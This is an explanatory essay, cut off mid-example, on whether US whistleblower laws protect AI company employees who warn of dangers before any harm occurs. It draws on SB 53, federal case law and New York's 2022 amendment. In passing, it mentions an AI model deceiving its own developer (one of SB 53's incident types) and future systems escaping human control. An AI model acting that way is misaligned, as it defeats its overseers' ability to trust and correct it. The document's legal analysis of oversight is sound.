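# Whistleblower protection for AI safety reports: must harm have happened first?

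## What the law has to decide before it protects a warning

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, these laws are many separate state and federal statutes, some of them decades old. They vary widely in effect, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators by two advocates of stronger protection. Each statute must define the reports it covers. A covered report is called a protected disclosure, and punishing a worker for one is called retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, harassment, cut hours and threats of any of these. Some laws cover only reports of harm or lawbreaking that has already occurred, while others cover reasonable warnings of future harm.

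Suppose an engineer on an AI company's safety team tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The engineer's manager plans to release the model on schedule. Nobody has been harmed, and the engineer knows of no statute that forbids the release. The engineer writes to the state attorney general, and a week later the company fires them.

Two disputes of roughly this kind reached the news in 2026. Around the start of October, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff. They alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's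 safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else" and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. In June, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over his firing (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

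### Dismissal at will, and what a claim must show

American law gives the engineer very little protection by default. An employer can generally dismiss a worker who has no written contract for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as Muhl (2001) put it in *The employment-at-will doctrine*. Judges have made three main exceptions to this rule, known as employment at will. A dismissal may be unlawful if it violates public policy, an implied contract or an implied promise of good faith.

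According to NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, the presumption is still strong. Employees have trouble fitting their circumstances into an exception, and some states do not recognise all three. The public-policy exception is the closest to the engineer's case, but most states accept only policy already written into a source such as the state constitution, so the exception is a poor fit for a danger too new for any legislature to have addressed.

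That leaves the whistleblower statutes, which don't always protect workers. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes the case of Coward, a Georgia worker whose employer, MCG, wanted statements from its staff after a suicide attempt. Coward told her supervisor that the attempt was possible only because of severe understaffing, and MCG fired her. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed at summary judgment, where a judge can reject a case without a trial.

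An employee who sues under such a statute has to prove, in outline, that the report was a protected disclosure, that the employer then harmed the employee at work, and that the report helped to cause that harm. Causation is hard to prove because employers can usually offer another reason for what they did. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think it is almost impossible for anyone to prove retaliation.

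Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then avoids liability only by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence, a much heavier burden, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. They also recommend that courts presume retaliation whenever the punishment follows within 90 days of the report, as it did for the engineer.

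All of this applies only if the report was a protected disclosure. If the legal definition excludes the report, a company could fire the engineer for making it, admit that, and still break no whistleblower law.

That definition partly depends on who receives the report. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, California's general whistleblower law (section 1102.5 of its Labor Code) covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to correct the problem. The engineer's letter to the attorney general meets this requirement, but a conversation with METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose contacts with OpenAI staff figure in the October dispute, would not obviously meet it.

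### Four triggers, from strict to loose

The rest of the definition is the trigger, meaning the fact or belief that brings protection into force.

Under the strictest trigger, realised harm, protection begins only once death, injury or large damage has occurred. The engineer would have no protection until somebody had used the model's help to hurt people.

An actual-violation rule can protect a report before anyone is hurt, but only if the employer has actually broken the law. The employee therefore bears the risk of legal error, because even an honest, well-informed report loses its protection if a court later accepts the company's reading of the statute. The engineer is unprotected under this rule too, because no statute prohibits the release.

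California's section 1102.5 is broader because it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated the law. The engineer could be wrong about the law and still be protected. But the belief must still concern a violation of some existing law, and there may not be one that covers the risks of a new technology. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn in 2024, the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet", as Sayidali and colleagues observe. Some of the allegations against xAI might be protected and others not for the same reason, since a complaint about discriminatory bias can be based on discrimination law, while a complaint about safety may have no statute to support it.

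The danger standard is the loosest of the four. It protects a reasonable belief that a practice endangers public health or safety, even if nobody has come to harm and the practice is lawful. New York's statute covers what an employee reasonably believes to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", wording that appears in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The engineer does best under this rule. A court would consider whether an informed colleague could have drawn the same conclusion from the test results.

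The order of strictness is only rough, because each trigger picks out a different kind of fact. Here is how four sample reports fare, on the assumption that the employee knows when a practice is lawful unless the row indicates otherwise:

| Report | Realised-harm trigger | Actual-violation rule | Reasonable belief in a violation | Danger standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful practice has killed someone and continues | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected |
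| The company skipped a compulsory filing; nobody is in danger | Unprotected | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| The company made a valid filing that the employee reasonably thinks unlawful; nobody is in danger | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected | Unprotected |
| A lawful practice could kill people but has hurt nobody | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected |

Ganz and Koch recommend that an AI statute cover both dangers and violations. Covering both would protect reports of a skipped filing that poses no danger, as well as reports of a lawful practice that could kill people.

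### When, how large, how sure, and who

People arguing about these laws often conflate four questions that a legislature can answer separately. One is whether the law protects reports made before harm occurs or only those made afterward. A statute can protect advance warnings and still be narrow in every other respect.

A law may also set a size threshold, a minimum scale of harm below which a feared harm does not count, however likely it is. Under SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models, the danger must come from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. LawAI points out that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. Someone whose warning falls below California's threshold is unprotected because the feared harm is too small, and would be unprotected even if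 the accident had already happened.

The law must also decide whether the employee needs proof, a reasonable belief, or only good faith. Ganz and Koch call a belief reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would share it in equivalent circumstances. Good faith is easier to satisfy, since an honest belief is enough even if the grounds for it are weak. A threshold for the size of the harm can make the required certainty harder to reach, because the engineer may have solid grounds for thinking the model dangerous but none for putting the toll above 50. LawAI expects that having to make that estimate will deter employees from reporting at all, because AI risks are novel and probabilistic.

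Finally, the law has to decide who can claim the protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees but not contractors, although AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). For warnings of danger where no law has been broken, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of certain serious incidents. That very likely includes an engineer on the safety team, but probably not a salesperson who saw the same test results.

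Because raising risks is part of safety staff's ordinary work, an employer may argue that a researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job and made no protected disclosure. Lawyers call this the problem of duty speech, and Ganz and Koch want statutes to cover such reports explicitly.

### Protecting a report and requiring one

Whistleblower protection is also separate from a company's duty to report incidents. Protection limits what an employer can do to an employee who has chosen to report. The incident-reporting duty requires the company to inform an authority, usually by a deadline, but does not by itself protect the job of the employee who noticed the problem.

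A legislature may have good reason to give a company's duty to report and an employee's protection different triggers. The duty needs a definite event to start the deadline, and a company could hardly report every hazard its engineers imagine. An employee's warning needs no such event. SB 53 includes both a reporting duty and protection for employees' warnings. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred; the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

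The company's duty and the employee's protection overlap when a company misses the 24-hour deadline. The company has then broken the law, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe so can report the violation under California's ordinary rule. LawAI concludes that an employee who relies on the deadline will probably be protected only if harm has already occurred, except in cases of deception. Anyone who looked only at this route could wrongly conclude that the whole statute protects employees only after harm has occurred.

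### How rare a harm-first rule is

Few whistleblower laws protect a report only if harm has already happened. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and with California's health care law, and found that all of them protect reports made before harm occurs. This is a news outlet's comparison of only a few statutes, but it covers several industries in which accidents kill people.

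The current dispute is about laws, especially SB 53, that critics say in effect protect employees only after harm has occurred. The same article classed SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, but listed a predicted AI catastrophe among the things an employee may report. LawAI reads the statute as protecting some employees who raise reasonable concerns before concrete harm occurs.

The argument for protecting early warnings is that insiders see a danger first, and that their reports are most useful while someone can still prevent the harm. If the law protects employees only after people have been hurt, the protection comes too late for a report to help those people.

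The argument against broad protection is that a forecast is harder to check than an accident, so the law may protect mistaken or self-serving reports that damage a company and expose its trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for protection, the number who might exploit it unfairly "goes really high".

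Neither argument settles the matter alone. Ganz and Koch cite a figure from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%, but fraud has normally already happened when it is reported, so the figure doesn't show how well insiders predict accidents. Gandhi worries about how many people have protection and what they do with it. A legislature can respond by limiting who is covered or by requiring reasonable grounds, without making anyone wait for an injury. Between 2019 and 2021, economists tested whether looser protection increases false reports, and by how much.

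## 1978 to 2011: US federal law protects warnings of danger

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 prohibited federal agencies from punishing an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believed to be evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 kept this danger standard, which is still in force. The law also protects disclosures about violations of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority. A disclosure needs to fit only one of these categories, so a federal employee can report a dangerous practice even if no law forbids it.

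In 1978 a Senate committee gave two examples to show which disclosures it meant to protect, and the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit quoted them in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment would not. The engineer would not have to wait until someone was hurt, because a cooling system can be inadequate for years before it fails. But the engineer has identified a particular machine and a particular way it could go wrong.

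The act covers federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it does not cover private-sector workers, whom federal law generally protects only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Congress later made an exception for government contractors, extending the danger standard to them as a pilot in the defence authorisation act for 2013 and permanently in 2016, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of safeguards for a possible government project to build AI at or above human level. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law also covers employees of subcontractors and grant recipients.

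That could matter to staff at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Department of Defense announced partnerships with all four in July 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported. It is less clear whether the contractor law would help an engineer worried about a purely commercial release, since Congress wrote it to police federal contracts and grants.

### Whirlpool: refusing the work

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court considered whether workers at private companies must wait for an injury before the law protects them. The case began at Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing fallen objects from the screen and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They usually stood on the iron frames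 that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step onto the mesh itself.

Several workers had fallen partly through the mesh screen, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Whirlpool began installing heavier wire in 1973. On June 28, 1974, before the work was finished, a maintenance worker fell through a section of the old mesh and died. The company made some repairs and ordered its maintenance staff to stay off the screen and its frames.

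Nine days later two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. On July 9 they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the local office of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The director told them, adding that they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing". Deemer spoke to an OSHA official the same day. The next night their foreman ordered both men onto a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's new rule, and they refused. Whirlpool sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

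The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish workers for using any right the act gives them, such as asking OSHA for an inspection. The act doesn't list a right to refuse an order, but the Secretary of Labor had added one by regulation for narrow circumstances. The worker must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position must see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to go through the usual enforcement process. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem.

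The usual process was slow here. OSHA cited Whirlpool over the death and proposed a $600 penalty. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company another six months to correct the hazard.

A trial judge found that the men's fear was genuine and the danger real, but ruled against them because he thought the regulation went beyond the act. An appeals court disagreed, and so did a unanimous Supreme Court. Justice Stewart reasoned that the act's purpose is to prevent deaths and injuries through standards and inspections. He wrote that the act "does not wait for an employee to die or become injured", so it would be odd to read it as denying workers the freedom to leave a place they reasonably believe is highly dangerous when they have no other way to avoid the danger. The act also requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are "likely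 to cause death or serious physical harm", but inspectors can't be in every factory all the time.

Whirlpool replied that Congress had rejected two similar ideas in 1970. One would have let workers stay away from toxic substances on full pay, and the other would have let Labor Department officials shut a plant temporarily. The Court thought neither was comparable to the regulation. The toxic-substances proposal applied only after a 60-day wait, so it did not cover emergencies, and Congress had objected mainly to the pay. The shutdown proposal would have given officials power over a whole business, whereas the regulation lets workers remove only themselves.

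Workers who rely on this right can't make the employer repair anything, and they risk losing their jobs if a court later decides that they acted unreasonably. The Court also left open whether Whirlpool had to pay the two men for the six hours.

*Whirlpool* protects workers who refuse tasks that endanger them, not workers who report a danger. A worker had also already died falling through the mesh, so the danger was evident when Deemer and Cornwell refused to work on it. Still, the Court's reasoning does not depend on that death, because it was based on what the men could reasonably believe about the shift ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a similar right on an AI project would let a contractor decline their own duties but not halt the project.

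### Chambers: the police chief and the budget

The fullest judicial account of "substantial and specific" comes from the case of Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the US Park Police in 2002. Her officers patrolled federal parks, monuments and parkways in the Washington area. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers discussed the consequences with a *Washington Post* reporter and a staff member of the House subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's budget.

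The *Post* ran its article on December 2, 2003. It attributed several statements to Chambers:

- Accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often did the work recommended for four.
- There were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces.
- Twenty unarmed guards would soon start work around the monuments.
- She had asked for $8 million more for the following year.

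Three days later her supervisor put her on leave, and in July 2004 the department dismissed her on six charges of misconduct. An administrative judge upheld four of them. Two were based on the interview, one for public remarks about security and the other for disclosing budget deliberations. The other two concerned disputes with her supervisors from earlier in 2003. The department had taken no action over those disputes until she spoke to the press.

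Chambers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals. In 2006 a majority of its members treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy. They held that the law protects such a disagreement only when reasonable people could not debate the policy's legitimacy. That test is very hard to pass in a dispute over a budget, because reasonable people can defend almost any budget.

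The Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, rejected the test in 2008. It belongs to claims of gross mismanagement, the judges held, and danger is a separate item in the statute. A remark can criticise a spending decision and also disclose a danger that results from it. The judges then set out three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough:

- **How likely the harm is.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
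- **How soon it may come.** Harm expected in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **How grave it is.** The court looks at the potential consequences.

How likely the harm is and how soon it could occur determine whether the danger is specific, and how severe it would be determines whether the danger is substantial. The judges did not assign numbers to any of these factors.

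They sent the case back, and the Board's two members ruled against Chambers again, for different reasons. One thought the law protected some of her statements but that the department would have dismissed her anyway, and the other thought it protected none of them. Chambers appealed a second time, and the Federal Circuit decided that appeal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010).

This time the court itself decided that the remark about the parkway was a protected disclosure. More traffic accidents are a serious danger to the public, and Chambers had named both this specific consequence and its cause, the cut from four officers to two. The danger was not speculative, because the accidents had already happened.

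The court asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably have reached her conclusion, so she did not have to prove that the officers' absence caused the accidents. Her expertise in public safety counted in her favour, and her own supervisor had acknowledged that changes in highway patrols could affect traffic safety.

The court did not protect Chambers's disclosure of the $8 million request in the same interview. She argued that the figure was part of her warning because too little money meant too few officers, which meant danger. But she conceded that the figure by itself revealed no danger, and the court held that disclosing it was not part of her warning about safety. An employee who mixes a safety warning with confidential background can therefore be protected for the warning and still be disciplined for the background.

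The ruling on the parkway remark nevertheless invalidated the whole charge about security remarks. The department had based that charge on one set of statements, so the Board could not drop the protected remark and punish Chambers for the rest. The court left the Board to decide whether the department had "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her for the other misconduct alone.

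In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board decided that it did not. The Board concluded that the department would have taken no action if Chambers had kept quiet, and it cancelled the leave and the dismissal. She was to return to her post on January 31, 2011, more than seven years after the interview, with back pay and interest (Associated Press, 2011).

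### How specific a forecast has to be

Chambers won on a remark about accidents that had already occurred, so her victory doesn't by itself show that the federal standard protects a pure prediction. She also made a prediction the day the article appeared, when she emailed the House staff member about how a shortage of officers affected the force's ability to prevent "loss of life or the destruction" of a monument. The Federal Circuit did not rule on that email in 2010 because the charges still in dispute rested entirely on the *Post* interview.

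The earlier decisions that the court reviewed are better evidence. The court found that employees had succeeded when they showed either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". Two of the four cases it listed involved people who were already ill. One worker had coughed up blood because of an agency's sandblasting, and another had irritated skin and eyes and repeated sinus infections that he blamed on residue from the missiles he took apart.

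The other two cases involved harm that had not yet happened. In *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992), a designer of body armour complained that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armour could be killed or maimed. The Board held that the law protected his complaint, and the Federal Circuit affirmed. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a proposal, not yet adopted, to hand safety management to people without the right training. The court held that her allegations were detailed enough for the Board to hear her case, a narrower ruling than the one in *Braga*.

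In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that the law doesn't protect disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". This is more plausibly read as excluding bare possibilities than all future harm. Taken literally, it would rule out every early warning and come close to requiring that harm had already happened. But the court repeated the line in 2008 just before explaining how to weigh harm in the near and distant future, which would be pointless if future harm never counted.

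The Board had stated the limit more usefully in *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), where it refused protection for a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing. Braga's complaint is easily specific enough, because he could compare the strength of the mines with the strength the armour was meant to withstand, and another engineer could check the comparison. The environmental employee in the Senate's example might well have been right that the agency was failing, but had not made a claim that anyone could check.

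The statute's provision on lawbreaking also covers reports of violations that have not yet happened. In *Reid v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2007), the Federal Circuit held that an employee need only reasonably believe that a violation is imminent. A federal worker who learns that an agency is about to break a safety rule is therefore protected when reporting it beforehand.

### Rail, aviation and motor vehicles

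Congress has written separate whistleblower laws for private employers in transport, including aviation, motor vehicles and rail. Only one of these three laws fits well with the description that San Francisco Public Press gave them all in its 2025 comparison, which was that they protect reports of "any safety hazard or law violation".

The rail statute protects an employee who reports "in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", as quoted in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025). This protection applies even if the railway broke no rule and nobody was hurt. A rail employee needs only good faith, while a federal employee needs a reasonable belief.

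The aviation statute, section 42121 of title 49 of the US Code, is narrower. It protects information about an actual or alleged violation of Federal Aviation Administration rules or other federal law on aviation safety. It does not cover an engineer who believes that an aircraft meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

The motor-vehicle statute, section 30171 of the same title, covers information about a defect in a vehicle, a failure to comply with safety standards, or a breach of the manufacturer's duties to notify and report. An employee can report a defective part before it has hurt anyone, but a hazard that isn't a defect or a breach does not obviously qualify.

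None of the three laws requires an employee to wait for an accident, so the newspaper's main point about timing holds. But their differences would matter a good deal to anyone copying one of them for AI. A law limited to violations still covers many dangers in aviation, which has detailed rules for much of what can go wrong with an aircraft, but it would cover far fewer in an industry with few safety rules.

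### Dangers that are hard to date

Even the federal danger standard may not suit AI well. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the nature and timing of risks from powerful AI may be extremely hard to predict, and that experts' estimates differ widely, so an employee may struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger".

Under the *Chambers* factors, a warning about a catastrophe does very well on gravity but may do badly on likelihood and timing. The court did not say that enormous consequences can make up for a low probability. Its statement that a danger arising only under improbable conditions "should not enjoy protection" suggests that they can't, even though a 1% chance of a million deaths is an excellent reason to speak up.

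How much this matters depends on the warning. The engineer with the pathogen results has a test that others can repeat, a release date and an identifiable kind of harm, which is close to what Braga had. The engineer's case is weakest on likelihood, because the harm would also require somebody to misuse the model. A researcher who warns that systems a few years away may escape human control is in a worse position, closer to that of the Senate's environmental critic, even if the argument is sound.

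Sayidali and colleagues are more confident in the standard, and argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They are right about the case law, but an employee who speaks before any harm occurs can still lose a case because the harm was too uncertain.

Hastings-Woodhouse reports that H. Wu's paper *AI Whistleblowers* suggests the law should also protect employees who reasonably believe their disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Employees would no longer have to show that the catastrophe was likely or near. A researcher who put the chance at one in a thousand could qualify by explaining why outside scrutiny would lower it.

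The test's drawback is that it sets no minimum reduction in risk. Almost any disclosure about a safety procedure at a leading AI company might slightly reduce the chance of disaster, so employers would struggle to know which reports the law covered. A legislature could require a meaningful reduction, but courts would then have to estimate probabilities after all.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to keep the federal phrase in the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, partly because it has three decades of case law behind it. Wu's test would have no case law at first, so the first employees to rely on it would have to find out in court what it meant.

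## 1984 to 2022: New York demands a real violation, then drops the rule

When New York passed a whistleblower statute for private-sector workers in 1984, federal employees could already report a danger even if no law had been broken. The New York statute, Section 740 of the Labor Law, used the federal phrase, "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", but required the danger to come from an actual violation of a law, rule or regulation by the employer.

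This actual-violation rule, which lasted until January 2022, is the closest historical parallel to a rule that protects employees only after harm has occurred. It did not require anyone to have been hurt, but under both rules, protection depends on a fact the employee may be unable to establish when deciding whether to speak.

### A compromise after three failed bills

Sherno's *The Court of Appeals cracks open the small door* traces the law to the case of Joseph Murphy, assistant treasurer of American Home Products. Murphy said the company fired him after twenty years because he had disclosed accounting manipulations of at least $50 million. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that he had no claim because employment was at will and any new exception was "best left to the Legislature".

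Legislators had been considering bills since 1981, partly because of press coverage of public safety disasters. They looked to Michigan, which had passed a law that year after an accidental mass poisoning of livestock and a chemical plant's release of toxic vapours. In both cases employees had known about the problem and had to choose between reporting it and keeping their jobs.

Bills that would have protected whistleblowers acting on a reasonable belief failed in 1981, 1982 and 1983. The New York Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that legislation "would open employers to false and malicious accusations". The 1984 law was a compromise. Its state Senate sponsor called it the broadest in the country, while the state's attorney general called it "a critical first step" and urged the legislature to fix its defects later.

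The statute protected an employee who disclosed, or threatened to disclose, to a supervisor or public body a practice "that is in violation of law, rule or regulation", but only if the violation created the danger. Before going to a public body, the employee had to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Independent contractors had no claim, and an employee had one year to sue, according to McKinney's Consolidated Laws of New York, *§ 740. Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021).

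The law required both a violation and a danger, which excluded many reports. In *Remba*, the New York Court of Appeals (1990) refused to protect an employee who objected to what she said was fraudulent billing of New York City, because the alleged fraud did not endanger public health or safety. Murphy's complaint about the accounts would presumably have failed for the same reason, even though his case helped prompt the law.

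### Bordell: a radiation estimate

Frank Bordell worked for General Electric as a health physicist at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory. His preliminary calculations suggested that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to trigger mandatory reporting under US Department of Energy rules. He told his superiors, was dissatisfied with their response and went to the department himself. The company suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that.

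Bordell's estimate rested on scientific assumptions that needed further investigation, but he said General Electric had stopped him from doing it. By the time his case reached the Court of Appeals, he had conceded that the company had not broken any law, rule or regulation. He argued that section 740 still protected him because he had reasonably believed the company had broken one.

Bordell lost at every level. In *Bordell v. General Electric Co* (1995), Justice Mercure wrote for the intermediate appeals court that a reasonable-belief standard would further the statute's "laudable purpose" of encouraging reports, but the judges thought the legislature had deliberately rejected it. Section 740 referred to a practice that "is" in violation, and the three failed bills had contained the looser test. In 1986 the legislature had also added reasonable belief to the parallel law for public employees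 without changing section 740.

The high court agreed in a short opinion, *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1996), which held that a claim "requires proof of an actual violation". Bordell had also cited an Energy Department order that barred contractors from punishing employees for good-faith complaints to the department. Mercure had rejected that argument as circular because Bordell's report could not have been about a dismissal that had not yet happened.

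The decision put the whole risk of error on the employee. Someone in Bordell's position could go to the regulator with an incomplete calculation and hope it was right, or wait for proof that only the employer could supply. An employer that stopped the investigation might also prevent the employee from getting the evidence needed for a claim.

Any excessive exposure in Bordell's case had already happened, so the uncertainty was about past events rather than a forecast. A rule requiring realised harm would have been even worse for him, because radiation can take years to cause illness.

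Later judges also applied the rule to less precise warnings. NYPPL's *Whistle blowing* (2011), a commentary on public employment law, describes an employee named Khan who thought some laboratories were unsafe. He cited no specific law that his employer had broken, and the court dismissed his opinion as "uncorroborated and unsubstantiated". In 2011, New York courts were still rejecting claims based on a good-faith, reasonable belief. As Sherno explains, the Court of Appeals later ruled in *Webb-Weber* that an employee's initial complaint need not name the law at issue. This made it easier to start a lawsuit, but employees still had to prove a violation in the end.

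### The argument for a firm rule

Employers argued that the rule provided certainty. The Business Council's *A.2139 (Benedetto) / S.1517 (Klein)*, a memo opposing one of the bills to change section 740, argued that protection needs "a firm standard". It warned that a reasonable-belief test could expose an employer to a lawsuit whenever an employee wanted a court to judge whether a belief was reasonable. The council also rejected the comparison with public employees, saying that government and business differ greatly in their missions and labour relations. In another memo, the council objected that a proposed definition of illegal business activity would cover every impropriety an employee could "conjure".

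This argument has some merit. A company can examine its own conduct and take legal advice, but it cannot easily find out what an employee believed or why. A mistaken accusation can also do damage before anyone disproves it, and under the actual-violation rule, a company that has obeyed the law at least never has to pay for dismissing its accuser.

But the rule is a poor filter for malice because protection doesn't depend on the accuser's motives. A spiteful employee is protected if the accusation is correct, while a conscientious employee who makes a mistake is not. A reasonable-belief test is also more demanding than the council suggested, because sincerity alone does not satisfy it. And section 740 already let a court order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if a claim had no basis in law or fact.

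The complaint that the definition was too broad is a separate matter, because a legislature worried about trivial accusations can limit the subjects employees may report and still protect those who make reasonable mistakes about those subjects.

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed the rule's other weakness, its dependence on existing regulations. Clark told the state Assembly, in *Testimony of Miriam F. Clark for National Employment Lawyers Association/New York*, that employers could lawfully fire hospital janitors for raising concerns about a lack of gloves and masks. Very few rules covered workplace safety in the pandemic, so a worker could be right about the danger and still have no violation to report. Clark represents employees' lawyers, who had an interest in a broader law, but her reading of the statute follows from its text.

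### What changed in January 2022

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on October 28, 2021, saying that "protecting workers must be part of our overall economic recovery efforts", according to Mondaq's *Reasonable Expansion New York Passes Additional Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. It took effect on January 26, 2022. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021), rewrote most of section 740:

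| Subject | Old law | Since January 26, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | The employer must have broken a law, rule or regulation | The employee must reasonably believe that the practice is unlawful |
| Danger | The violation must create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A reasonable belief in such a danger is enough without a violation, and a report of a violation needs no danger |
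| Sources of law | Statutes, ordinances, rules and regulations | Also executive orders and judicial or administrative rulings |
| People | Current employees | Also former employees and individual independent contractors |
| Job duties | No mention | Protection applies whether or not the report is part of the employee's job |
| Telling the employer first | Necessary before going to a public body | A good-faith effort is enough, with five exceptions |
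| Retaliation | Dismissal, suspension, demotion and other adverse employment action | Also threats, harm to a former employee's job prospects, and reports to immigration authorities |
| Time to sue | One year | Two years |
| Jury | No right to a jury | Either side can have a jury trial |
| Remedies | Court orders, reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal costs | Also pay in place of reinstatement, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton violations |

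The most important edit replaced "which violation creates and presents" with "or that the employee reasonably believes poses". The danger no longer had to come from a violation, and reasonable belief became the test for both violations and dangers. New York adopted the danger standard for private workers generally, including those at AI companies.

Bordell would have a much better case today. He went to his supervisors first, and a court would ask whether his calculations gave him reasonable grounds for concern. General Electric could not defeat the claim merely by showing that no violation had occurred. It also could not argue that he had only been doing his job.

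Under the new text, an employee can go to a public body without first notifying the employer if "there is an imminent and serious danger" to public health or safety. Three of the other exceptions apply when the employee "reasonably believes" something, such as that the supervisor would conceal the evidence, but this one lacks that wording. Read literally, it would deny protection to an employee who bypassed the employer solely because of a reasonable but mistaken belief that the danger was imminent, so the old risk may remain. An employee who has time to notify a supervisor can avoid this problem by doing so.

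Companies can still dispute whether an employee's belief was reasonable. In *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc*, a 2025 case in the New York courts, the defendant argued that its former employee could not establish a reasonable belief that it had broken the law. The Business Council was right that judges would have to examine such beliefs, though judges had been doing so for public employees since 1986.

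### Harassment reported too early

A reasonable-belief test can still leave early reports unprotected if the belief has to concern a violation that has already begun. Federal courts faced this problem in racial harassment cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to punish workers for opposing unlawful discrimination, and courts also protect workers who oppose practices they reasonably believe are unlawful. But harassment generally breaks the law only when it is severe or pervasive enough to create a "hostile work environment", which usually takes repeated incidents. A worker who complains after the first incident may therefore be complaining about something that is not yet illegal.

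In October 2002, Robert Jordan, a black network technician at an IBM office in Maryland, heard a colleague shout a racist remark at a television report about the arrest of two black men for a series of sniper shootings. Jordan told managers, and about a month later he lost his job.

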